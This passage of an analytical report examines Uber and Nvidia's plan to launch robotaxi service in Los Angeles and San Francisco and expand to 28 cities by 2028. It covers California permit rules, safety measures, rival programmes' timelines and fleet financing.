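Cities also differ in how often cars meet particular driving conditions. San Francisco has fog, cable cars and hills so steep that a driver can't see the road beyond the crest. Los Angeles has far more freeway driving, and rain is rare enough there that a summer of recorded driving might include none. A model can drive well on average across 1,700 cities and still drive poorly at one San Francisco junction that passengers cross every day.

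Engineers would need local recordings even if the model needed no further training, because they can only find that out by testing it on local scenes. The better the model generalises, the less data each new city should need. If the tenth city needs as many hours of recordings as the first, Nvidia is in effect teaching the model one city at a time. The companies have not published how much data each city needs. Retraining on one city can also make a model worse in another, so each update may require retesting in the cities that are already open.

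California's rules require a company to do its qualifying test miles in the area and conditions where it wants to operate. Makers of self-driving lorries may count some miles from other states, but the rules for cars contain no such allowance.

### Stage two: what does "operator-led" mean?

The term most likely means that Nvidia's software drives while a trained person sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Reuters paraphrased it as "operator-supervised", and Khosrowshahi has since spoken of cities with "vehicle operators". It could also mean an attendant in the passenger seat with a stop button, or someone watching from a control room. California would treat both of those as driverless, because its permit for testing with a driver requires a person in a seat from which they can drive the car. The companies would need a permit that is harder to get for either arrangement, so a test driver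 at the wheel is the best guess for Los Angeles and San Francisco, though other cities may differ.

California's test drivers must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one point for traffic violations, and have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. They also need training, including practice in recovering from dangerous situations. These rules do not require a camera to check that drivers are watching the road, and they limit working hours only for drivers of heavy lorries. An inattentive operator was the probable cause of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, so a camera is the most relevant safeguard, and the companies would have to supply it themselves.

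The word "launch" implies that the public will ride at this stage. If the companies use a testing permit, those rides will be free, because the DMV bars the developer from receiving any compensation for them. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets the same condition for its pilot permits, with or without a driver. Uber and Nvidia could therefore launch on time in Los Angeles with a service that earns nothing and has a human driver in every car.

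To charge fares in California with a driver on board, the companies would need a DMV deployment permit and the CPUC's drivered deployment permit. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company can qualify with 50,000 miles of supervised testing if its vehicle requires a driver, but those miles must be driverless if the vehicle can operate without one. Nvidia presents its system as Level 4, so it is unclear whether supervised testing would be enough.

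In Uber's programme with Lucid and Nuro, for example, Nuro tested its software in the Bay Area with safety drivers, and selected Uber employees then began to book rides through the app. According to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*, Nuro later received a CPUC drivered pilot permit. It already had the DMV's permit for driverless testing, so a company may have permission to test without a driver and still keep one in the car when it starts carrying passengers.

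The second stage provides the first real evidence of how the model itself drives, including how it recovers from small errors. Recordings of careful human drivers rarely show such recoveries. The operator's interventions show where small errors become dangerous. Passengers also create problems, such as asking to get out in a bus lane.

### Stage three: from empty cars to paying passengers

In the last stage nobody sits in the driver's seat, though remote assistants remain available. California splits this stage in two, so a company first tests without a driver and then applies for deployment.

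To apply for driverless testing, a company must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver, throughout the area and conditions it wants approved. To apply for deployment of a driverless car, it must drive another 50,000 without a test driver. These minimums are low enough that twenty cars, each driving 100 autonomous miles a day, would meet either one in 25 days. A company that already has a permit and wants to expand the area or conditions it covers must drive 25,000 miles. This lower minimum might apply if Nvidia qualified in one of the two launch cities and then added the other.

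To get a permit, the company must submit a "safety case" in addition to meeting the mileage requirement. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must cover the software, the vehicle, cybersecurity, maintenance and the people who help the cars remotely, among other things. The DMV may consult outside experts about it. The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether the documents are complete, but the rules for testing permits set no deadline for judging their content.

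For driverless testing, the company must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. If they declare an area off limits, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. It must also be able to immobilise a car remotely. The company has to send local authorities a list of the roads it will use, the hours and the number of vehicles, but the rules don't require the cities' consent.

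The CPUC's approval comes after the DMV's. For driverless service, the applicant writes a passenger safety plan explaining how it will protect passengers without a driver present. For paid driverless service, staff review the application and draft a resolution for the commissioners to consider, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September.

Both agencies stay involved after the launch. In August 2026, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved. Uber and Nvidia expect to use several makes of car, so they may have to repeat some of this work for each one.

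Regulators can also restrict a company's permission after granting it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard and banned it from every freeway in the state, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once that year, after similar incidents in May, and had recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such situations. Uber and Nvidia gave unpredictable construction zones as their first example of what Alpamayo is for, and Waymo, the most experienced company in the business, still makes mistakes in them.

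The ban did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a company's hours, area or fleet size, or require a person in the car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, links these powers to the case of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the company.

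The rules may change again before Uber and Nvidia apply. The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued in August 2026 to have the new DMV regulations repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Ride-hail drivers and local officials have also asked the CPUC to hand control of driverless cars to local leaders (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*). If the CPUC agreed, Los Angeles and San Francisco could each set conditions that the state does not.

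### Germany and Japan

Uber has announced robotaxi programmes in Munich and Tokyo that use other developers' software. Neither city is known to be among the 28, but German and Japanese law show how much the last stage can vary.

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads since it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The federal motor transport authority gives technical approval for the vehicle, and an authority designated by a state such as Bavaria approves the area where it will run. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to remotely switch the system off or authorise a manoeuvre. Germany has no equivalent of California's two rounds of 50,000 miles.

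Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. The vehicle needs national approval, and the operator must appoint someone to supervise the service. The operator also needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission asks the mayor's opinion before it decides. Local government therefore has a more formal role in Japan than in California.

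A California permit would not be valid in either country, though Nvidia could reuse some of the evidence behind it. Potter describes Halos Safe, a product Nvidia wants to use to connect test results and fleet data in a form that regulators can trace, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. None of the European projects at Nvidia's October 2026 event was a full commercial service, and most still needed approval.

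### How can anyone tell that a car is ready?

Crashes per mile are the most direct measure of safety, but serious crashes are too rare for a new fleet to measure their rate. If a car averages *λ* crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*n*. A fleet that drove California's 50,000-mile minimum without a crash could therefore still have a true rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one serious crash per million miles, it would need to drive three million miles without one, which is 60 times the minimum.

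Crash totals are also hard to interpret without the miles driven by the same cars and the severity of the crashes. Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to the federal road safety agency in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 briefing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) records that test cars in the state covered more than 9 million miles in a year. These two figures don't give a crash rate, because the crashes come from the whole country and include cars in commercial service. Of the 218 injury crashes that companies had reported since 2021, 183 caused only minor injuries and seven caused serious ones.

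A crash count also doesn't show who was at fault. According to research that the California State Assembly cites, 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The driver behind is often to blame, but a robotaxi that brakes hard for no good reason makes such crashes more likely. Federal investigators examined Cruise for this kind of braking and closed the case after the company recalled its software.

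Human interventions are far more frequent than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. Until April 2026, companies testing in California had to report each "disengagement", meaning each time the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The numbers were easy to compare but also easy to misread, because a company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the testing more dangerous. An intervention also doesn't show what would have happened without it, though developers can estimate that by replaying the scene in simulation.

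California has replaced disengagement reports with narrower ones:

- **System failures** are malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably. A test driver who takes over because working software has made a bad decision may not have to report it.
- **Hard braking** counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second. Companies report it only during testing and only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, which leaves out many city-centre streets.
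- **Immobilisations** are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. If a remote assistant gets the car moving again with advice, the stop does not count, however long the queue behind it.

The last of these covers a problem that crash statistics miss. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025 and the traffic lights went out, Waymo cars stopped in the road, which a measure based on injuries would not have recorded.

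All these counts can miss a rare fault until it causes a crash. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, hit a traffic sign in California. Tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic program to wrongly flag the car's estimate of its own position as incorrect, and the driving system shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. No plausible number of test miles would reliably reveal such a fault. This is the best argument for the safety case, in which a company explains how it looks for hazards it has not yet met. But because the company writes the safety case, a reviewer can check what is in it more easily than notice what is missing.

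The DMV's application rules set minimum mileages but no maximum rate of crashes or interventions. First the developer and then the regulator must judge, from several imperfect measures, whether to let a car drive alone. Nvidia has not published any of these measures for DRIVE AV on the streets of Los Angeles or San Francisco.

### Has the first stage begun in Los Angeles or San Francisco?

By early December 2026, neither Uber nor Nvidia appeared to have announced that data collection for their joint service had begun in either city. This is weak evidence that it had not begun, because the work needs no permit if humans drive, and a car covered in cameras attracts little notice in San Francisco. A sighting would also prove little. In November a blogger filmed an Nvidia vehicle crossing a bridge in Vienna, but Herger (2026), in *NVIDIA Vehicle Spotted in Vienna*, does not indicate what it was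 doing there.

Uber's driverless Lucid test cars in the Bay Area will carry employees before the public, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). In Las Vegas, Uber customers can already ride in driverless Motional cars, as Broderick reported on 2 December in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Both programmes are giving Uber experience of the third stage, but neither tests Nvidia's driving software.

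Official lists, though not fully up to date, show which permits Nvidia held. In March 2025, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* included Nvidia among the companies allowed to test with a driver. That permit covers every public road in the state, so Nvidia could have tested in both cities without further DMV approval. It must be renewed at least every two years. Nvidia was not listed for driverless testing or deployment, and Uber was on none of the lists. Mercedes-Benz, whose S-Class is the most likely car for the launch, had a deployment permit, but only for a system that drives on freeways by day at up to 40 mph and needs a human ready to take over.

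In August 2026, the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* listed neither Nvidia nor Uber. It could be missing a recent approval, because it omitted the permit that Nuro had received earlier that year and still showed Cruise's suspended permits.

Uber may never appear on these lists, because the DMV issues its permits to the "manufacturer", which can be the developer of the self-driving technology, the carmaker that builds the vehicle or a company that installs the technology in it. In the Lucid programme, Nuro holds the permits. Nvidia or a carmaker would probably have to hold them here, which could make Nvidia the licensed carrier of Uber's passengers. The CPUC normally requires a carrier to own or lease its vehicles, so if Uber or outside investors bought the cars, Nvidia, as the carrier, would have to lease them or ask for an exemption. The companies have not said which of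 them will apply.

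## Can the companies keep to the timetable?

Uber and Nvidia have a fair chance of opening a small service in Los Angeles and San Francisco by the end of June 2027, as long as every car still has a human operator. Driverless service in 28 cities by the end of 2028 looks unlikely. The companies would have to open cities faster than Waymo did in 2026, its busiest year so far, and their software had no published record of driverless service by December.

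### One new city a month, or more

After the first two cities open, 26 remain. How quickly the companies must open them depends on when the first two open and on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year.

| First two cities open | 26 more by 1 January 2028 | 26 more by 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 2.2 a month | 1.1 a month |
| 30 June 2027 | 4.3 a month | 1.4 a month |

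Uber probably uses "by 2028" to mean by the end of 2028. In November 2026, Khosrowshahi forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of that year and more than 2,000 "d'ici 2027" ("by 2027"), according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), a French report on Uber's results. The two forecasts can't both be for the end of 2026, so "by 2027" must mean some time during 2027, and "by 2028" may likewise mean some time during 2028. The evidence is thin, because the French translation may not match Khosrowshahi's wording exactly.

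Each city takes months to prepare, so even at the slower pace the companies would have to work in many cities at once. Suppose a city needs six months of data collection and nine months with operators before its cars run driverless. At 1.1 to 1.4 cities a month, between 16 and 22 cities would be in preparation at any time. Each would need a depot, trained operators and local recordings, and many would have a different regulator.

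For the last city to go driverless by 31 December 2028, cars would need to be recording its streets by the end of September 2027 and carrying passengers with operators by the end of March 2028. If Los Angeles also had nine months of service with operators, it would go driverless between October 2027 and the end of March 2028. The companies would therefore have to start work in all 28 cities before their system had carried passengers without an operator in any of them. A serious fault exposed by driverless service in Los Angeles could then delay every other city, although one software update might also fix it everywhere.

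### How long other companies took

| Programme | Supervised driving began | Driverless service began | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | April 2017 | October 2020 | Three and a half years |
| Motional and Uber, Las Vegas, from the first pilot | 2022 | 2 December 2026 | About four years |
| Motional and Uber, Las Vegas, from the 2026 launch | 13 March 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Just under nine months |
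| Lucid, Nuro and Uber, Bay Area | Around the end of 2025 | First quarter of 2027 (plan) | 12 to 16 months, if on time |
| Uber and Nvidia, Los Angeles and San Francisco | First half of 2027 (plan for passenger service) | "By 2028" (plan) | At most 18 to 24 months |

Las Vegas is the most encouraging precedent for the Nvidia plan because Motional, Hyundai's self-driving company, took the same steps through the same app. Dnistran reported in March 2026, in *Hyundai's Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Could Be Your Next Uber In Las Vegas*, that Motional's cars had begun to carry Uber customers with a safety operator at the wheel. They served designated spots on Las Vegas Boulevard, downtown and in a shopping district near the airport. The companies expected to remove the operators by the end of the year and did so four weeks before that deadline.

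But Motional and Uber had been testing together in Las Vegas since 2022, as TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) points out. The nine months were only the last part of a much longer effort, which produced driverless service in one city. Motional plans to expand, but its chief executive, Laura Major, would not tell reporters where.

The Lucid–Nuro programme is closer to the Nvidia plan in location and timing. It began driverless tests on 24 November 2026 in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, south of San Francisco. By then its cars had driven with safety operators in the Bay Area and Houston for almost a year, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. Employees are due to ride next, followed by the public in the first quarter of 2027. Houston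 is the next US market planned.

Uber's programme with Lucid and Nuro is already late. Uber had expected to open it to the public in 2026, and on the August results call Khosrowshahi still included it among the launches due before the end of the year. The delay is only a few months, but it came even though Uber had chosen the car and the software well over a year earlier. If Nvidia began supervised tests in Los Angeles on 1 January 2027 and then took as long as Lucid and Nuro expect to, the public could ride there without a driver in the first half of 2028. That would still be in time for the later deadline but would leave at most a year for the other cities to follow.

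Waymo offers the best evidence of how quickly a company can expand after its first city. In October 2025 it served the public in five metropolitan areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) with roughly 2,000 vehicles. By December 2026 it was in 15 US cities, according to TechSpot, and had roughly 4,000 vehicles. It added ten cities in about 14 months, or 0.7 a month. Uber and Nvidia need to add cities at one and a half to two times that rate. Waymo had already run a driverless service for five years when it sped up.

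Waymo may become even harder to match. It plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a headline on InsideEVs. That would be five times its present fleet.

Across all its partners, Uber has expanded more slowly than Waymo. In November 2025 it named four cities where it had launched autonomous vehicles: Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh. It expected to be in at least ten by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. By August 2026 it was in seven and had raised the year-end target to as many as 15. It had added about three cities in nine months, and to reach 15 it needed eight more in under five. The launches Khosrowshahi listed would have added only four new cities or regions: the Bay Area, London, Tokyo and Zagreb, though he said there could be more.

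### Could later cities go faster?

The first city is usually the slowest, so multiplying Motional's nine months by 28 would probably overstate the time needed. In its August remarks, Uber wrote that "commercialization compounds", meaning that each launch improves its operations and makes the next one quicker. Waymo's history supports this. It took three and a half years to remove the safety drivers in Phoenix, and later added ten cities in little more than a year. Uber did not publish how long each of its own launches took, which would be the obvious way to check its claim.

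Khosrowshahi also told analysts that models which learn to drive from large amounts of data are quickly replacing the "if this happens, do that" rules that companies such as Waymo and Nuro spent years writing. A model can apply most of what it learned in one city to the next, where hand-written rules may need rewriting.

Igal Raichelgauz, who runs Autobrains, a rival developer of driving software, said self-driving would not spread by "relying on a single model to solve every driving scenario". He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Autobrains sells a system that combines several specialised AI agents, but Nvidia published his remark in its own release about the Hyperion hardware that Autobrains uses. Neither company has yet proved its approach with a driverless service in many cities.

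Shared hardware should help, because if every car has the same computers and similar sensors, Nvidia can improve its software once and send the update to all of them. Having several carmakers also protects the plan if one is late, which matters because Stellantis does not intend to start production until 2028. But each new model needs its own engineering work. Khosrowshahi said Nuro had to adapt its software to the Lucid's weight and connect it to the car's controls. Nvidia would have to do the same for each make in the fleet, and a heavy van brakes and turns differently from a Mercedes saloon.

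Uber's existing business is a more certain advantage. A new robotaxi company with 100 cars may keep customers waiting, and it cannot easily add cars on a busy Friday night. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, cites reports that Waymo's customers have waited 10 to 20 minutes longer than Uber's or Lyft's and sometimes paid 20% to 50% more. Uber can send a human driver when no robotaxi is free or the destination is outside the area they serve. It can therefore start a robotaxi service in a city with very few self-driving cars, which makes the planned 28 cities easier to reach.

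ABI Research called the October 2025 agreement a "watershed moment" and expected any early success to lead quickly to widespread use, because fares can fall when there is no driver to pay, though it wrote that the pace "remains to be seen". Its enthusiasm depends partly on mistakenly reading the 100,000 vehicles as a commitment by Uber.

### What could slow the plan down?

Nvidia has developed driving software for years, but running a driverless service involves problems that may not show up in tests with an operator. If an operator takes over a car that is blocking the street, nobody learns how long it would have stayed there. Waymo has thousands of cars on the road and is still finding such problems. Nvidia would face them for the first time while expanding to new cities every month.

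Regulators control part of the schedule. California requires separate mileage and permits for driverless testing and for commercial service, and the other cities are on four continents. Tesla has made expansion easier by staying in a few states, but Uber and Nvidia can't reach 28 cities that way. According to TechSpot, Tesla offers driverless rides in eight cities, five in Texas and three in Florida, where state rules cover every city.

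Khosrowshahi doesn't want to rush regulation. Asked about it in August, he mentioned cars that had driven unsafely near school buses, got in the way of emergency vehicles or stopped when traffic lights lost power. He also worried about robotaxis blocking the streets of Washington during a presidential motorcade. He said "sometimes you got to slow down" to get rules that last. This is sensible for a company that needs the goodwill of hundreds of mayors, but it does not suit a timetable that requires at least one new city a month.

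Weather will matter more after California. Most commercial services are still in warm southern cities such as Phoenix, Dallas and Miami. Waymo has moved into Denver but has warned that severe weather could force it to stop there. The companies have not named the other 26 cities, so outsiders can't tell how many get snow. If they choose warm, dry places first, they will move faster at the start and leave the hardest cities until the deadline is near.

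Other companies using Nvidia's technology have set slower schedules. Foxconn plans to start a robotaxi service in Taiwan in 2028, first on routes between airports and cities, with Kaohsiung as an early location. Bolt, which has chosen the same Nvidia software as Uber, does not expect to start collecting data in Madrid until 2027. Both may have their own reasons for caution, such as when their cars will be ready, but neither expects Nvidia's technology to make a city-by-city launch quick.

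### Who would pay for the cars?

Uber can probably afford a small launch. If it ends 2026 with 700 autonomous vehicles in 15 cities, it will have an average of about 47 in each. At that average, 28 cities would need about 1,300 cars. Khosrowshahi expects the Lucid robotaxi to cost $70,000 to $80,000, so 1,300 would cost roughly $100 million. Uber generated more than $10 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the year to June 2026.

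At the same price per vehicle, a fleet of 100,000 would cost $7 billion to $8 billion, most of the $10 billion that Uber expects to commit to all its self-driving partners. That $10 billion also has to cover shares in other companies, as well as depots and other infrastructure. Uber also aims to spend about half its free cash flow on buying back shares, and it plans to complete its takeover of the delivery company Delivery Hero in the second half of 2027, partly with borrowed money.

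Whether the cars earn back their cost depends on how busy they are. Khosrowshahi said the number of trips a robotaxi on Uber makes each day is often in the mid-20s to low 30s. If a $75,000 car makes 27 trips a day and lasts five years, its purchase price comes to about $1.50 a trip, before charging, cleaning, insurance and remote assistance. With half as many trips, it comes to about $3.

Operators would cost far more than this. If an operator earns $30 an hour and the car runs for 16 hours a day, nine months of supervised service costs about $130,000 per car, well above the price of the car. California would not let the companies charge fares under a testing permit, so they might have no income to offset this cost. They would have good reason to keep the supervised fleets small and would be strongly tempted to remove the operators early.

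Uber's deals with Lucid and Rivian show how it might finance an Nvidia fleet:

| | Lucid | Rivian | Nvidia plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's investment in the partner | $500 million | $300 million, and up to $950 million more if Rivian meets its targets | None announced |
| Vehicles | At least 35,000 | 10,000, with an option for up to 50,000 | No figure for the 28 cities |
| Buyer | Uber and its partners | Uber or its fleet partners | Not disclosed |
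| Cities | Bay Area first, then Houston | San Francisco and Miami in 2028, 25 cities by 2031 | Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027, 28 cities by 2028 |

The Rivian contract protects Uber in several ways. Rivian must first meet milestones, and Mathews found in Rivian's filings that the contract bars it from selling fully autonomous vehicles to Uber's direct rivals for a period. Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026) reports the wording "Uber or its fleet partners", which also leaves room for someone else to own the cars. Uber and Nvidia have not published any comparable terms.

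The Rivian schedule, which Uber announced three days after the Nvidia timetable, is also much slower. After the first two cities in 2028, Uber would add 23 by 2031, or about one every two months. The pace is slower partly because Rivian had not started producing the R2 or finished its self-driving system, which uses Rivian's own chips. Still, the schedule that Uber backed with its own money allows at least twice as long per city as the Nvidia plan does.

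A signed order also doesn't guarantee that the cars will be delivered. In August an analyst asked whether Lucid could still deliver, given recent news about the company. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was cutting costs and that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund supported the company. The fund is also a large investor in Uber. Carmakers that work with Nvidia, such as Mercedes-Benz, are financially stronger than Lucid, but they have not announced a robotaxi order from Uber.

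Uber would prefer to share the cost. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that for every dollar Uber had put into its self-driving partners, they had raised another $2.50 from other investors. Outside investors in the cars will want to know how long a robotaxi lasts, how many trips it makes and what it is worth second-hand, and no one knows this yet for a car with Nvidia's software. Uber may therefore have to buy the first cars itself.

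Szumski (2026), an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, thinks Uber is better off when its partners own the cars. In *Uber Earnings*, he sees a risk that Uber will have to finance vehicles and keep them on its own books, which becomes more likely as Waymo enters more US cities without Uber. He adds that a shortage of human drivers abroad could force Uber to adopt self-driving cars sooner than it would like and at a worse return. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, is more optimistic. According to TechSpot, he sees self-driving cars as on course to earn Uber more than human drivers do, which implies that they don't yet earn more.

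### What have the companies said since March 2026?

Uber has kept the plan but says little about it. Khosrowshahi gave it one sentence on the August results call. The self-driving section of Uber's written remarks that day named Autobrains, WeRide, Nuro, Wayve and Zoox, but not Nvidia. Nvidia may be missing only because Uber was describing the past quarter and launches due in 2026.

The vehicle forecast from November is more informative. More than 2,000 vehicles in 2027 would be nearly three times the 700 expected at the end of 2026, but the forecast covers every partner, including those already carrying passengers. Even if all 1,300 additional vehicles ran Nvidia's software, they would barely be enough for 28 cities at Uber's current average, and Lucid will take some of them. The forecast is a fiftieth of the 100,000 that S&P Global Mobility thought Uber intended to have by then. Khosrowshahi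 said Uber was now concentrating on commercial execution, and Krishnamurthy promised to hold self-driving investments to demanding standards, as ABC Bourse reported. Neither remark suggests that Uber will spend heavily on cities just to meet a target.

Nvidia's main addition was the Munich programme with Autobrains, which it announced on 1 June 2026 for "later this year". Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's self-driving business, stressed that the software could work in different makes of car. The companies had not named a carmaker, but Nvidia said they would do so later in the year.

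The companies can use Munich to test some of what the 28-city plan needs, including Hyperion's sensors and computers in daily use, German approval and Uber's ability to look after the cars, but they can't test DRIVE AV there.

Munich's launch date was in doubt by the summer. Two months after Nvidia's announcement, Khosrowshahi did not include Munich when he went through the launches due by the end of 2026. In November 2025 Uber had listed the city as a market for "2026-2027", so a 2027 launch would still fit Uber's schedule, though it would be late by Nvidia's.
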